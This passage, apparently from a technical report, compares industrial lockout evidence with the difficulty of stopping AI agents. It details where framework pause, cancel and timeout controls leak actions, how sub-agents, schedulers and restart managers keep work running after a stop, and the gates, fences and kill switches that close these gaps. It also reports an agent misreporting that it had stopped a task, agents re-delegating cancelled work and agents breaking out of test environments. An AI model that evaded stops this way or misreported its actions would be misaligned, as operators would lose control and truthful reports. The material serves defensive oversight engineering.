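NIOSH's investigations do not provide a national count of maintenance deaths. FACE operated in only 20 states during the period the 1999 review covered, and NIOSH said then that no detailed national figures existed. Because the programme investigates only deaths, it has no record of jobs where a worker isolated a machine properly and finished safely.

Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues (2008), in *Circumstances of Fatal Lockout/Tagout-Related Injuries in Manufacturing*, drew on a larger set of cases. They read OSHA's summaries of 592 fatal incidents from 1984 to 1997, which killed 624 people, and classified each by what the workers had done to control the energy:

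| Energy control | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely no attempt at lockout | 348 | 58.8% |
| Probably no attempt | 55 | 9.3% |
| Attempt failed through human error | 31 | 5.2% |
| Mechanical failure despite energy controls | 7 | 1.2% |
| Unclear | 151 | 25.5% |

Classifying the reports took some judgement. A second person coded a tenth of them and agreed with the first coder on this question 80 percent of the time.

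The researchers suggested that lockout works when people use it properly, because so few deaths followed an attempted lockout. That inference is plausible, but it depends on how often workers lock machines out, which the researchers could not measure. Excluding unclear cases, 38 fatal incidents followed some attempt to control the energy and 403 did not. If workers made such an attempt on half of all jobs, the risk of a fatal incident per job was about a tenth as high with an attempt as without one. If they made one on only a tenth of jobs, the risk was nearly the same either way.

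A study of Maine's wood-products industry partly avoids this problem by including people who were not hurt. It compared 157 injured workers with 251 uninjured ones and found that the injured were about a third as likely to work somewhere with a lockout programme. OSHA, which cited the study in 2000, acknowledged that this association did not establish a direct link. Employers with lockout programmes may also be more careful in other ways.

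### Whether the 1989 rule reduced deaths

When OSHA reviewed its lockout rule in 2000, it concluded that the rule was working and should stay unchanged. Besides the Maine study, it relied on figures from two unions. The car workers' union reported that lockout-related deaths fell by 20 percent a year between 1989 and 1997. The steelworkers' union reported a 55 percent fall at ten companies between 1990 and 1997.

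These figures cannot show that the rule caused the decline. *Effects of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's control of hazardous energy* (Bulzacchelli, Vernick and colleagues, 2007) pointed out that the car industry data covered only the years after the rule, so nobody could compare them with the earlier trend. The steel data gave lockout deaths only as a proportion of all deaths, which can change when other kinds of death become more or less common.

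Their own study compared death rates before and after the rule took effect in January 1990, using national data from 1980 to 2001. Death records have no code for lockout failures, so the researchers counted all machinery-related deaths in manufacturing. Earlier research had attributed 43 to 76 percent of machinery-related deaths to uncontrolled energy. The researchers compared the trend with trends in two groups of deaths that the rule should not have affected: machinery deaths in construction, which the rule excludes, and manufacturing deaths from other causes.

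The rate of machinery deaths fell almost equally fast in manufacturing and construction from 1990, so something other than the lockout rule was probably making machinery work safer in both industries. The manufacturing rate barely changed during the 1980s, then fell by an average of 4.59 percent a year from 1990. The construction rate fell by 4.53 percent a year over the same period, after a much slower decline in the 1980s.

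After adjusting for the economy, the make-up of the workforce and the general trend, the researchers estimated that the rule changed the rate by +0.05 deaths per 100,000 full-time production workers. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.14 to +0.25, so they found no detectable effect. The result changed little when they assumed that the rule took effect gradually, or that employers had begun to comply as early as 1988.

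OSHA had expected the rule to prevent 85 percent of deaths from hazardous energy. The researchers calculated that this would mean 64 to 113 fewer machinery deaths in manufacturing each year, and estimated that they had a 50 to 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of that size. They also equated an increase of 0.05 in the rate with about seven deaths a year, so the favourable end of their confidence interval corresponds to roughly 20 fewer deaths a year. The result is fairly good evidence against a reduction as large as OSHA forecast, but the study could easily have missed a smaller one.

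Bulzacchelli and colleagues stressed that their result did not mean that lockout is ineffective. Some employers had been adopting lockout voluntarily since the 1970s, so the rule may have changed little at their plants. Others may have ignored the rule, which was among those OSHA inspectors most often cited employers for violating. The 2008 study gives some support to the second explanation. Workers had definitely not attempted lockout in 59.6 percent of the fatal incidents before 1990 and 57.2 percent afterwards. If many more workers had started locking machines out, that share should have fallen further.

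To get more people to use lockout, Bulzacchelli and colleagues recommended stronger enforcement, more training and keeping locks close to the switches. They also favoured machines that workers can maintain without touching moving parts, because this protects them even when they don't follow the procedure.

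## Why pause commands let actions through, and how an outside gate blocks them

OSHA does not accept a stop button as isolation because the control circuit behind it can fail. Agent frameworks have similar controls, which wait for a person's approval, cancel a run or end it at a deadline. In *Stop Means Stop*, published in July 2026, the independent researcher Sajjad Khan tested these controls in six widely used frameworks. All six let actions through after apparently stopping.

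### Four conditions for a real stop

Khan set four conditions, one for each thing an operator might expect a stop to do:

1. While an approval gate waits for a person's decision, none of the effects it is supposed to hold back happen.
2. An effect that the person rejects never happens.
3. Each intended effect happens at most once, even if the framework pauses and resumes the run.
4. After the framework reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, that run causes no further effects.

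An action counts as an effect once the tool can no longer take it back. For example, handing an email over for delivery is an effect, but drafting it is not.

No framework promises all this in writing. Khan inferred the conditions from the commands' names and the documentation. For example, LangChain describes the interrupt command in LangGraph, which it develops, as a way to "pause graph execution at specific points", and the graph is the whole workflow. Khan therefore treats the failures as mismatches with what operators expect and leaves the developers to decide which are bugs.

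The tests used very small workflows and no AI model. Ordinary functions stood in for the agent's tools, and each effect was a line added to a log, which showed when and how many times it happened. Khan decided in advance what would count as a failure, so each test had a yes-or-no result. Without a model there was little randomness, and any failure had to come from the framework. Tests like these can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is.

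| Framework | Parallel action ran during an approval | Action repeated on resume | Action landed after cancellation | Action landed after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | Yes |
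| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on worker threads | No |
| CrewAI | No gate to test | Not tested | Yes | Action finished late, then the timeout error appeared |

CrewAI asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no gate for a parallel action to get past.

### How an action gets past an approval gate

Frameworks save time by running independent actions in parallel. A LangGraph workflow consists of nodes, each containing some code, that run in steps. All the nodes that are ready run together, and the next step begins when they finish. An approval gate suspends only the node that contains it.

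Suppose the invoice agent receives an invoice with new bank details for a supplier, which can be a sign of fraud. Its workflow asks a manager to approve the new details while a parallel branch pays the invoice.

1. LangGraph starts both branches in the same step.
2. The approval branch reaches its gate and stops there.
3. The payment branch has no gate, so it sends the payment and the bank accepts it.
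4. The step ends. LangGraph saves the run and returns control to the program that started it, which tells the manager that the run is waiting for approval.
5. The manager rejects the new details, but the money has already gone.

The manager could not have prevented this by answering faster, because in every failing test the parallel action finished before any program could have relayed a decision. Khan tried pauses from zero to two seconds in LangGraph, and the action ran during the pause in all 20 trials at each length. In another demonstration, the parallel branch sent a real web request to a local server, and it arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

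The other frameworks organise parallel work differently but have the same gap. In OpenAI's framework, for example, it appears when a model requests several tools in one reply. According to OpenAI's guide to approvals, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool that needs review. The other tools requested in that reply still run without waiting.

To find out which actions get through, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph. Each workflow had three to eight nodes, one approval gate and up to three actions with effects.

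| Position of the action | Ran while the gate waited |
|---|---|
| Parallel to the gate, in the same step | 577 of 577 |
| Parallel to the gate, in a later step | 0 of 331 |
| Behind the gate | 0 of 363 |

LangGraph stops only at the end of the step that contains the gate. Developers can prevent consequential actions from running before the pause takes effect by placing them all behind the gate. This is harder when the model decides during the run which actions to take together.

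### Repeated actions and late actions

An approval gate can also make an action happen twice. When a person approves a waiting run, LangGraph restarts the node from its beginning instead of continuing from the gate. If the invoice agent pays a deposit and then asks, in the same node, for approval to pay the balance, it pays the deposit again after the approval.

LangChain documents this behaviour and suggests that developers put effects after the gate, move them into a separate node, or make them idempotent, so that doing them twice has the same result as doing them once. Setting a supplier's address is already idempotent, but sending a payment is idempotent only if the bank recognises the duplicate. In a LangChain forum thread, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, developers who needed some code to run exactly once per pause described splitting their nodes as "ceremony forced by the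 runtime".

In Khan's tests, the Microsoft, OpenAI and LlamaIndex frameworks avoided repeating completed work by keeping a record of it. But a record helps only if the framework saves it reliably. Khan found that if LangGraph crashes while saving its state, one machine may repeat a completed action while another does not. Several other developers reproduced the duplicated effects.

Cancellation fails for a different reason. Frameworks often run a tool on a worker thread, a separate line of execution, so that a slow tool does not hold up the rest of the program. Python has no safe way to force a thread to stop, so the framework can stop waiting and report a cancellation, but the thread still completes its action. Khan saw this in all five Python frameworks.

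Asynchronous Python tools, which hand back control while they wait, cancelled cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools completed their actions after cancellation. The same cancel button can therefore work for one tool and fail for another, and the operator may not know which kind is running. A software update can also change how a tool runs. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* records that version 0.8.0 moved ordinary synchronous tools onto worker threads.

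Timeout behavior varied more. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no built-in time limit for a whole run in the tested versions, so Khan used the programming language's timeout instead. The calling program received a timeout error, but the action still happened afterwards. CrewAI kept the calling program waiting past the deadline until the action had finished, then reported a timeout. Both behaviors are risky for payments, because people often retry a payment that seems to have timed out. OpenAI's framework avoids the problem by rejecting time limits on tools it cannot interrupt.

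### How often models cause the leak

The parallel leak happens only if an approval and another action occur in the same step. To measure how often models group their requests like this, Khan wrote ten tasks, each with one consequential tool and two read-only lookups. GPT-4o requested the consequential tool together with a lookup in 14 percent of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash never did.

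Khan then took three tasks likely to cause the leak and connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow:

| Model | Runs in which the action happened during the approval |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 (18%) |

Whenever a model grouped its requests, the action happened during the approval. GPT-4o had similar results with LlamaIndex (121 of 300 runs) and LangGraph.js (143 of 300).

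These figures probably overstate the danger to most real agents. The tests used tasks likely to cause the leak, and the workflow let the consequential action run alongside the approval gate without waiting for approval. If a developer had required approval for the consequential tool itself, that tool would have waited and only the harmless lookups would have run. The 215 runs mainly show how often the models grouped their requests.

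On tasks that Khan had not written, the models mostly acted one step at a time. GPT-4o and Claude worked through simulated customer-service cases from the τ-bench benchmark and used tools in 431 turns. About one in seven of these turns contained several requests, nearly all of them lookups. In 71 turns a model requested a consequential action, never alongside a lookup. Only GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together, which it did in 9 of the 52 turns where it requested any.

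Whether a model requests several actions at once seems to depend heavily on the task. Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each involved two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result may not hold for newer models. Many jobs need more than one consequential action. The reference solutions for τ-bench include at least two in 45 of 115 retail tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks.

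Khan also found 13 public reports of failed stops from other developers. Five involved parallel approvals, but none described an action that ran while someone was deciding. This is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare, since operators may not notice them.

For someone pausing an agent to repair it, the cancellation failures matter more than the approval leak, because a single slow tool on a worker thread is enough to cause them, no matter how the model groups its requests.

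### Whether a different engine or a newer version helps

One alternative is to rebuild the agent on a durable-execution engine, which records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Khan repeated the tests on Temporal, a well-known engine, using a workflow that waits for an approval message. Temporal's developer guide *Human-in-the-loop AI agent* shows the same kind of wait, which can last for days if necessary.

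When Khan forced Temporal to replay a run, it returned the recorded result of a completed action instead of repeating the action. But an action in a parallel branch still ran while another branch waited for approval, and actions still took effect after timeouts. Cancellation worked only for tools that regularly checked in with the server. These results don't contradict Temporal's documentation, which never suggests that waiting in one branch pauses the others.

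The frameworks have released new versions since July. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), a November paper on containing faults in groups of agents, lists the stop controls in some of them. Cancelling a run in OpenAI's framework still did not stop synchronous tools. LangGraph could cancel many runs at once, but a tool call might already have started. CrewAI still had no cancel command, although developers could add a check before each tool call. LangChain's documentation, updated for a later version than the one Khan tested, still describes restarting the node from its beginning.

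It is unclear whether any framework has fixed the parallel leak. When Khan checked in July, LangGraph's developers had fixed several related bugs, but a request for a general solution was still open. Zhan and colleagues relied on documentation and released code and did not repeat Khan's tests. They found that every check the frameworks offer before an effect runs inside the framework's own process, not at the system that carries out the effect.

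### The argument for a separate gate

Khan argues that actions get through a pause because of two design choices. Frameworks let the branches of a step run at the same time, and each branch completes its own effects. An approval gate suspends only its own branch, and nobody can deliver a decision until the step is over. An action in a parallel branch can therefore be ready to take effect before anyone has decided.

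An action running in parallel with one that awaits approval will go through despite the pause unless something holds it back. If the framework's schedule holds it back, every parallel action with an effect must wait for the approval, and the framework has to run them one at a time. The only alternative is a component outside the schedule that admits each action individually, according to what people have decided.

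The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't prove that the component must be outside the framework. Khan accepts that framework developers could build it in. Serialising actions may also slow an agent only slightly in many cases, since lookups and calculations can continue and an invoice agent loses almost no time by sending its payments one at a time. τ-bench's standard agent goes further and discards every tool request after the first in each turn.

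The main reasons for using an outside gate are practical. A company may use several frameworks and update them often. One gate can cover them all, so the company doesn't have to wait for each developer to fix the problem. A gate can also catch repeated and late actions, which serialising would not.

### How the gate works

Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Developers add a wrapper, about 22 lines of Python, around each tool that can change something. Before acting, the tool sends the gate the run's identifier, a key that names the intended action, and whether it needs approval. The gate then makes these checks in order:

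1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool carries out an action only after the gate releases it. In the bank-details example, the payment branch would still run, but the gate would hold the payment until the manager decided. This works only if the developer has marked payments as needing approval. The gate does not check whether another branch is waiting, so it would release an unmarked payment immediately.

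An action's key needs to stay the same when a framework repeats the action. If a payment's key is its invoice number, the gate detects the repeat and blocks it, but if the software creates a new key for each attempt, the gate treats the repeat as a new payment. Different payments need different keys, because the gate blocks a second payment with the same key.

When Khan repeated the live-model test with the gate in place, no action happened during an approval in any of the 1,200 runs. The gate also blocked every type of failure Khan had measured in the six frameworks.

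To check whether the gate would obstruct legitimate work, Khan ran 20 τ-bench retail tasks with every action approved immediately. The gate released all 20 writes (actions that changed data) and added about 1 millisecond to each, while the tasks typically took more than half a minute. Saving each decision to disk, so that the gate can recover after a crash, raises the delay to roughly 10 milliseconds. Both delays are tiny compared with the time a person needs to approve a payment.

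If a tool cannot reach the gate, it must not act, so a gate failure also halts the agent's work. The gate also needs careful testing. During development, randomised tests found a sequence of requests that could make it release the same action twice, and Khan fixed the fault.

All these results depend on every action passing through the gate, a requirement called complete mediation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* traces the principle to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic work on computer security. A tool that a developer forgets to wrap can act without any check, like the air line that the South Carolina millwright left connected.

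Khan suggests using the operating system to block a tool's network connections to anything except the gate. A tool that someone forgot to route through the gate then fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. In tests, Linux refused such connections. A real deployment would also need a permitted route for the payments that the gate releases, and separate restrictions on changes to shared files.

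The gate cannot recall an action after releasing it. It also cannot pause a whole run and resume it later, because cancelling a run blocks it permanently. For maintenance, an operator could cancel the old run and restart the work under a new identifier. Distributed systems, in which many computers share work or data, have long used a similar method to block outdated requests.

### Leases, fences and epochs

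Suppose several computers share a file and only one may write to it at a time. A lock service gives one of them permission, often as a lease, which expires unless the holder renews it. If the holder crashes, its lease runs out and another computer can take over.

A computer may check that it holds the lease, freeze for a minute, lose the lease to another computer, then resume and write to the file anyway. Checking more often does not solve this, because the computer can always freeze between its last check and the write.

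The solution is to have the file store check each write. Each time the lock service grants a lease, it issues a higher number, called an epoch or fencing token, which the holder attaches to every write. The store rejects any write whose number is lower than the highest it has received. This rule is called a fence, and Khan compares the gate's block on cancelled runs to the fences used with lock services such as Google's Chubby.

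SoundGate still leaves a small gap, because it checks the action before the tool carries it out. A tool could receive a release, freeze, and then act after the operator has cancelled the run. If that action were a payment, a fence at the payment service would block it.

In the invoice example, the agent's current epoch is 7. The agent's credentials include that number, and every payment request carries it. At 01:40 the operator's pause raises the epoch at the payment service to 8. A file store can learn a new number from the next holder's first write, but a paused agent has no next holder, so the pause command must update the payment service directly. From then on, the service refuses requests marked 7:

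- At 01:41 it takes the payment queued at 01:39 and refuses it.
- At 02:00 the scheduler starts the payment job. The job runs, but the service refuses its payments.
- The access token is valid until 02:30, but the service refuses any payment made with a copy of it, including one from the sub-agent.

Nobody receives credentials marked 8 until an authorised person lifts the pause. The restarted agent can then make payments, but any old request marked 7 still fails, even if it arrives a week later. The agent must not be able to change the number in its credentials, or it could mark its own requests 8.

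The payment service must check the epoch when it accepts a payment into the queue and again when it pays. The second check and the payment must be a single operation, so that a pause cannot take effect between them. Zhan and colleagues use a gateway that rechecks each action just before sending it to a device. The gateway holds a software lock during that check, and a stop command must acquire the same lock, so a stop cannot take effect during the check.

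With a fence, the operator does not have to find every piece of pending work, which matters because much of it may not exist yet. In tests of groups of agents that had read faulty data, Zhan and colleagues counted 76 harmful actions that could still be prevented when an alert arrived. The agents had issued only one of them. The other 75 would have come from tasks that had not yet run, so cancelling queued requests would have missed them.

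A fence takes effect only when the stop command reaches the service. In the same tests, the slowest commands to the busiest site took more than two seconds. If the operator cannot reach the service, a short lease provides a backup. If the invoice agent had a two-minute lease instead of its 60-minute token, and the pause stopped its renewal, its authority would end by 01:42. However, a fault in the renewal system would also stop a healthy agent.

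A fence protects only the services that check it. After 01:40 the child process can still overwrite invoice files, because the file system does not check the epoch. The sub-agent can still send emails through its own provider. To block these actions in the same way, the company would need a fence at each of those services and proof from each provider that its fence is working.

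## Stopping subprocesses, scheduled jobs and delegated work

Where a service has no fence, an operator has to stop the agent's work directly. That work can continue after the agent stops because something else keeps it running, such as the operating system, a program that restarts failed software, a schedule, a queue or another company's computers. The operator needs a separate stop command for each of these.

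### Child processes

When a parent process ends on Linux, the system gives the child process a new parent and the child keeps running. On Windows, a child process can also keep running after its parent ends. Li and colleagues documented a case in which the coding agent Claude Code reported that it had stopped a background task whose process was still running.

The process group is the older of two ways Linux offers to stop related processes together. When someone types a command, the shell puts it and the programs it starts into one group, and Ctrl-C sends a signal to the whole group. But any program can leave the group by starting its own session. Background programs such as web servers often do this so that closing the terminal does not end them. If an agent has started a test server in its own session, a signal to the agent's process group will not reach the server.

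A program can ignore the ordinary termination signal, which lets programs save their work before ending, but it cannot block the kill signal or the signal that suspends a process.

The newer method is the control group, or cgroup, which containers also rely on. Every new process begins in its parent's cgroup and stays there even if it starts a new session. It normally can't leave without administrator rights. An operator can freeze everything in a cgroup with one command or kill it all with another. On recent versions of Linux, the second command also kills processes that start while it is running. Windows has a similar feature called a job object.

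For a pause, freezing processes has a clear advantage over killing them because it preserves the contents of memory for an engineer or investigator and does not need support from the agent framework. Docker, a widely used container system, can freeze a whole container from outside. However, the frozen processes still hold their credentials, and anyone able to unfreeze them can resume their work.

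An agent's cgroup contains only the processes the agent starts directly. An agent that can send commands to Docker can have Docker start a container, which gets a different cgroup. Work the agent sends to the machine's service manager also runs in a different cgroup. Freezing the agent's cgroup would leave both running, so an operator who wants to rely on freezing should deny the agent access to programs that can start other programs for it.

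### Software that restarts what an operator kills

Most Linux systems use a service manager called systemd to start background programs and keep them running. If a service is set to always restart and an operator kills its process directly, systemd starts a new one about a tenth of a second later by default. If the operator stops the service through systemd instead, systemd does not restart it, and normally also ends any child processes left in the service's cgroup.

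Even then, a timer can start the service again, and so can an incoming network connection if the administrator has configured that. An operator can prevent both by masking the service, which makes systemd refuse every attempt to start it until someone removes the mask. Masking is close to lockout, except that any administrator can undo it without a key.

Kubernetes runs containers across a cluster of machines. An operator declares how many copies of a program should exist, and a controller keeps creating copies until the number is right. If someone deletes a copy, the controller creates another, possibly on a different machine. To stop the program, the operator sets the number to zero. Some companies also run a tool that keeps restoring the cluster to a stored configuration, which can raise the number again unless the operator changes that configuration or pauses the tool.

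Kubernetes normally gives a program 30 seconds to finish after signaling it to stop, which is long enough for an agent to send several more payments. An operator can skip the wait with a forced deletion, but Kubernetes then removes the program from its records without waiting for confirmation from the machine that the program has stopped. If the machine has lost contact with the cluster, the program may keep running indefinitely without appearing in those records.

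Freezing can also set off a restart. A frozen program stops answering health checks, so Kubernetes may treat it as failed and replace it. The operator has to turn off the restart rule before freezing the program.

### Timers, webhooks and queues

A scheduled job may have no process to stop until it is due, so the operator has to suspend its entry in the scheduling service and check what suspension does there. In Kubernetes, applying the suspend setting to a running job ends its containers, but applying it to a recurring schedule only prevents future runs and doesn't stop one that has already begun. If the invoice agent's payment job ran in Kubernetes, an operator who suspended the schedule at 02:01 would also have to suspend the running job to stop that night's remaining payments. Some schedulers also start missed jobs as soon as the suspension ends.

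A webhook is a web request that one service sends to another when something happens, such as a supplier uploading an invoice. If a company uses a webhook to start its agent, any supplier can unknowingly start it during a pause. The operator can switch the webhook off at the sending service, or have the receiving system accept the request and store it for later. Refusing the request can postpone the problem, because many senders try again. Stripe, a payments company, retries a failed delivery for up to three days.

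Killing the program that processes a queue does not remove its work from the queue. In Amazon's queue service, a message is hidden from other workers when one collects it, but that worker must delete it after finishing. If the worker is killed or crashes first, the message reappears, by default after 30 seconds, and another worker can take it. This prevents a crash from losing work, but an operator who kills a worker halfway through a payment may cause a second worker to start the same payment.

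Engineers often drain a queue before maintenance, accepting no new messages and letting the workers finish those already waiting. Draining suits a planned update, when the waiting work is still wanted. It is the wrong way to impose a pause, because draining the invoice agent's queue would send the payment. Deleting the waiting messages prevents the payment but loses the record of what was due. Holding the messages in the queue is better. Google's Cloud Tasks, for example, lets an operator pause a queue so that it accepts new tasks but sends none out. Pausing a queue that several agents share stops work for all of them, so the operator needs to move the paused agent's messages to a separate queue and pause that one instead.

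### Why cancelling delegated work is only a request

Agents mainly use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach outside tools and data, and the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol to pass tasks to other agents. Both let the sender cancel work, but neither can ensure that the work stops.

In the November 2025 revision of MCP, the sender of a request can cancel it with a notification, which gets no reply. The receiver should then stop, but it may ignore the notification if it does not recognise the request, has already finished, or cannot cancel that kind of work. Losing the connection does not count as cancelling, so an operator who kills the agent framework cuts its link to an outside tool without cancelling the request.

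That revision also introduced longer-running tasks as an experimental feature. When a receiver accepts a request to cancel one, it must mark the task as cancelled before replying, but it only has to try to stop the work. The task must stay marked as cancelled even if the work runs to completion, so an operator can't tell from the status whether the work stopped. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the legal control of agents, cites a later revision of the protocol from July 2026, so some of these rules may have changed.

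A2A returns more information. The receiving agent replies with the task's new status, or with an error if it cannot cancel the task. But A2A deliberately lets agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or internal workings, so the sender can't inspect the receiving agent to verify its reply. If the receiving agent has passed part of the task to a third agent, it must also pass on the cancellation, and the sender may not know that the third agent exists.

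Stricter protocol wording would not solve the problem. The tool may have already sent its result or a payment when the cancellation arrives. It may also be running on a worker thread that its software cannot safely interrupt, as in Khan's tests. A protocol could help the operator considerably by requiring accurate reports of what stopped and what did not, but it could not reverse the payment.

A2A can also wake a paused agent. When an agent delegates a long task, it may give a web address for updates. If a message to that address starts the agent, an update about the sub-agent's success, failure or cancellation can wake it during the pause.

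### Shutting everything down in order

Lu proposes a procedure called coordinated shutdown for stopping an agent and everything it has started. The procedure is meant for tests of AI systems, where the testers control most of the environment, but a company that pauses a working agent has to deal with the same kinds of leftover work.

The procedure relies on a record that the surrounding software keeps while the agent runs. The record lists each piece of work the agent starts or delegates, including scheduled tasks, and the permissions that allow it. Agents must not be able to alter the record. To stop the agent, a shutdown controller finds the related work in the record, cancels running and waiting tasks, disables schedules and withdraws access. It also has to disable saved instructions and changed settings that could restart the work. If another agent has already acted on those instructions,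 the controller may need to stop that agent's work too.

Compiling such a list is much harder after the agent has stopped. A search of the company's machines would find running processes, but it could miss a job scheduled for next Tuesday in an outside scheduler or a task at another provider. Lu points out that if records are incomplete, a shutdown may have to interrupt unrelated work. For instance, if the scheduler's entries do not show which agent created them, the operator may have to suspend all of them, including the payroll job.

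Some programs start a task when they stop receiving a regular signal from the agent. Lu says the operator must disable that task before stopping the agent, because killing or freezing the agent would end the signal, and cutting its network connection or its access to the model could do the same. Engineers often set up such programs for good reasons, such as starting a backup when the main system fails. If the service has to continue during the pause, Lu would have a trusted replacement take over before the agent stops.

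The same reasoning applies to service managers, cluster controllers and timers, which can replace what the operator has stopped. In lockout, workers similarly isolate the compressed air supply before they release the pressure.

Operators should usually stop an agent before cancelling the work it has delegated, so that it can't delegate that work again. Lu describes how an agent can plan again, try another tool or delegate the task to someone else when its first approach fails. If a sub-agent's task is cancelled while the agent is still running, the agent may treat the cancellation as another failure and hand the task to a new sub-agent.

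An operator facing active harm doesn't have time to work through a long list before acting. If the affected services have fences, raising the epoch is a good first step because it blocks the agent's requests at once and normally leaves the regular signal running. The agent can still look for a way around the refusals, so the operator should stop it soon afterwards. Without fences, it may be better to freeze the agent immediately and deal with anything that starts as a result.

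When work cannot be cancelled, Sharma and Shah propose that the system record either an action to compensate for the effect or a limited plan for repairing it. If the invoice agent's sub-agent has sent a supplier the wrong payment date, the compensating action might be a correction from a member of staff.

### The invoice agent, stopped in order

Suppose the company also runs a monitoring program that starts a backup copy of the invoice agent after five minutes without a signal. The payment service has a fence, and the software around the agent has kept a record of everything it started. The operator could proceed like this:

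1. At 01:40, raise the epoch at the payment service. The service will now refuse the queued payment and any others sent under the old authority. The agent is still running and still sending its signal.
2. At 01:41, switch off the rule that starts the backup copy, then suspend the 02:00 payment job.
3. At 01:42, turn off automatic restarts for the agent and freeze its cgroup. This halts the agent's loop and the child process together, and an engineer can later look at the half-converted file.
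4. At 01:43, send the other provider a request to cancel the sub-agent's task, and record the reply.

If the operator had only raised the epoch and frozen the agent at 01:40, the backup copy would have started at 01:45. The fence would have stopped it from paying anyone, but it could have converted files and briefed its own sub-agent. The 02:00 payment job would also have started, and only the fence would have prevented its payments.

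Even if the provider replies at 01:44 that the task is cancelled, the operator should list the sub-agent as unconfirmed until there is evidence from the provider, or from the systems the sub-agent uses, that it has stopped.

### What the 2026 kill switches cut

Two large technology companies released controls for stopping agents in autumn 2026. The chipmaker NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. NVIDIA (2026) argues that agents need security controls that are independent of them, citing recent cases in which agents broke out of test environments. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a feature called AI Kill Switch on 3 November.

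NVIDIA's OpenShell is free software that runs each agent in a sandbox. A supervisor program checks the sandbox's outgoing requests, and the operating system's kernel limits which files and processes the agent can use (Mascellino, 2026, *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*). Deleting a sandbox stops all its processes and removes the credentials OpenShell supplied to it, according to NVIDIA's operator guide, *Manage Sandboxes*. Deletion therefore also ends the agent's child processes inside the sandbox, whatever session they belong to.

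Deletion is a poor way to pause an agent that somebody needs to repair, because it would lose whatever the processes held in memory. The guide describes commands for copying files out of a sandbox and reading its logs, but an operator would have to save anything useful before deleting it. The guide lists no paused state. Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, an entry in a directory of security products, records that version 0.1.6 added suspend and resume for sandboxes on 27 October, which is closer to what maintenance requires.

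The other part, Sentry, is optional and runs on a separate NVIDIA processor that handles network traffic. According to Mascellino, NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine or stop an agent within milliseconds. Because Sentry runs outside the agent's software environment, an agent that has taken over its own sandbox should not be able to switch it off. According to an AI-generated summary on NVIDIA's announcement, these processors sit on the machine's only route to the model in one of the company's data-centre systems. If so, Sentry could cut the agent off from the model as well as from its tools, but it could not stop a job that an outside scheduler already holds.

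CrowdStrike's switch has a narrower reach for now. CrowdStrike (2026) describes it as quick control over access to AI models and a foundation for wider containment. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch works through a gateway, a server that the agent's requests to its model pass through. When the operator blocks the agent there, the agent gets no more replies from the model. CrowdStrike is still developing controls for computers, cloud systems, identities, online applications and browsers. It says the ability to end processes on users' computers will come soon, but has given no date.

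Some coverage made the switch sound more complete. In a CNBC report, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, Subin (2026) described a tool that could stop agents, block them from relaunching and cut off their access to the company's network. Part of this description may refer to other features of Falcon Guardian, the product that contains the switch. For example, CrowdStrike lists a separate control over which agents may run on the computers it manages, which could prevent a relaunch there. Subin also reported that a person has to decide both to cut an agent off and to reinstate it.

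| Control | What it cuts | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting an OpenShell sandbox | Every process in the sandbox, and the credentials supplied to it | Outside schedules, messages that other systems have accepted, sub-agents elsewhere |
| NVIDIA Sentry | The agent's access to models, tools and services through the monitored hardware | Work already handed to other systems, and anything running on machines without Sentry |
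| CrowdStrike AI Kill Switch, as launched | The agent's access to its model through a connected gateway | Child processes, tool calls under way, schedules, queues and sub-agents |

If the operator had used only CrowdStrike's switch at 01:40, the invoice agent could not have planned anything new, but its child process would have kept converting files and the sub-agent would have kept working with its own provider's model. The 02:00 job would still have started, and if it was an ordinary script that needed no model, the switch would not have stopped it from paying. The agent's framework might also have treated the block as an outage and tried another model provider, if one was configured that did not go through the gateway.

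CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian includes something close to the record that Lu recommends. It keeps an inventory of running and dormant agents on Windows and macOS computers, with the name of each agent's deployer. It also traces what an agent does, from the user's prompt through each tool call to the resulting actions on the system. An operator could use that trace to find a child process that the kill switch had left running. A sub-agent on another company's computers would appear in the trace only as an outgoing request.

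## Withdrawing credentials and delegated permissions

An operator who cannot reach a sub-agent or an outside scheduler may still be able to withdraw the credentials it uses. If every service refuses those credentials, leftover work can run without changing anything on those services. But the operator revokes a credential at the organisation that issued it, and the services that accept it may not be notified until much later, if at all.

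### Access tokens, refresh tokens and API keys

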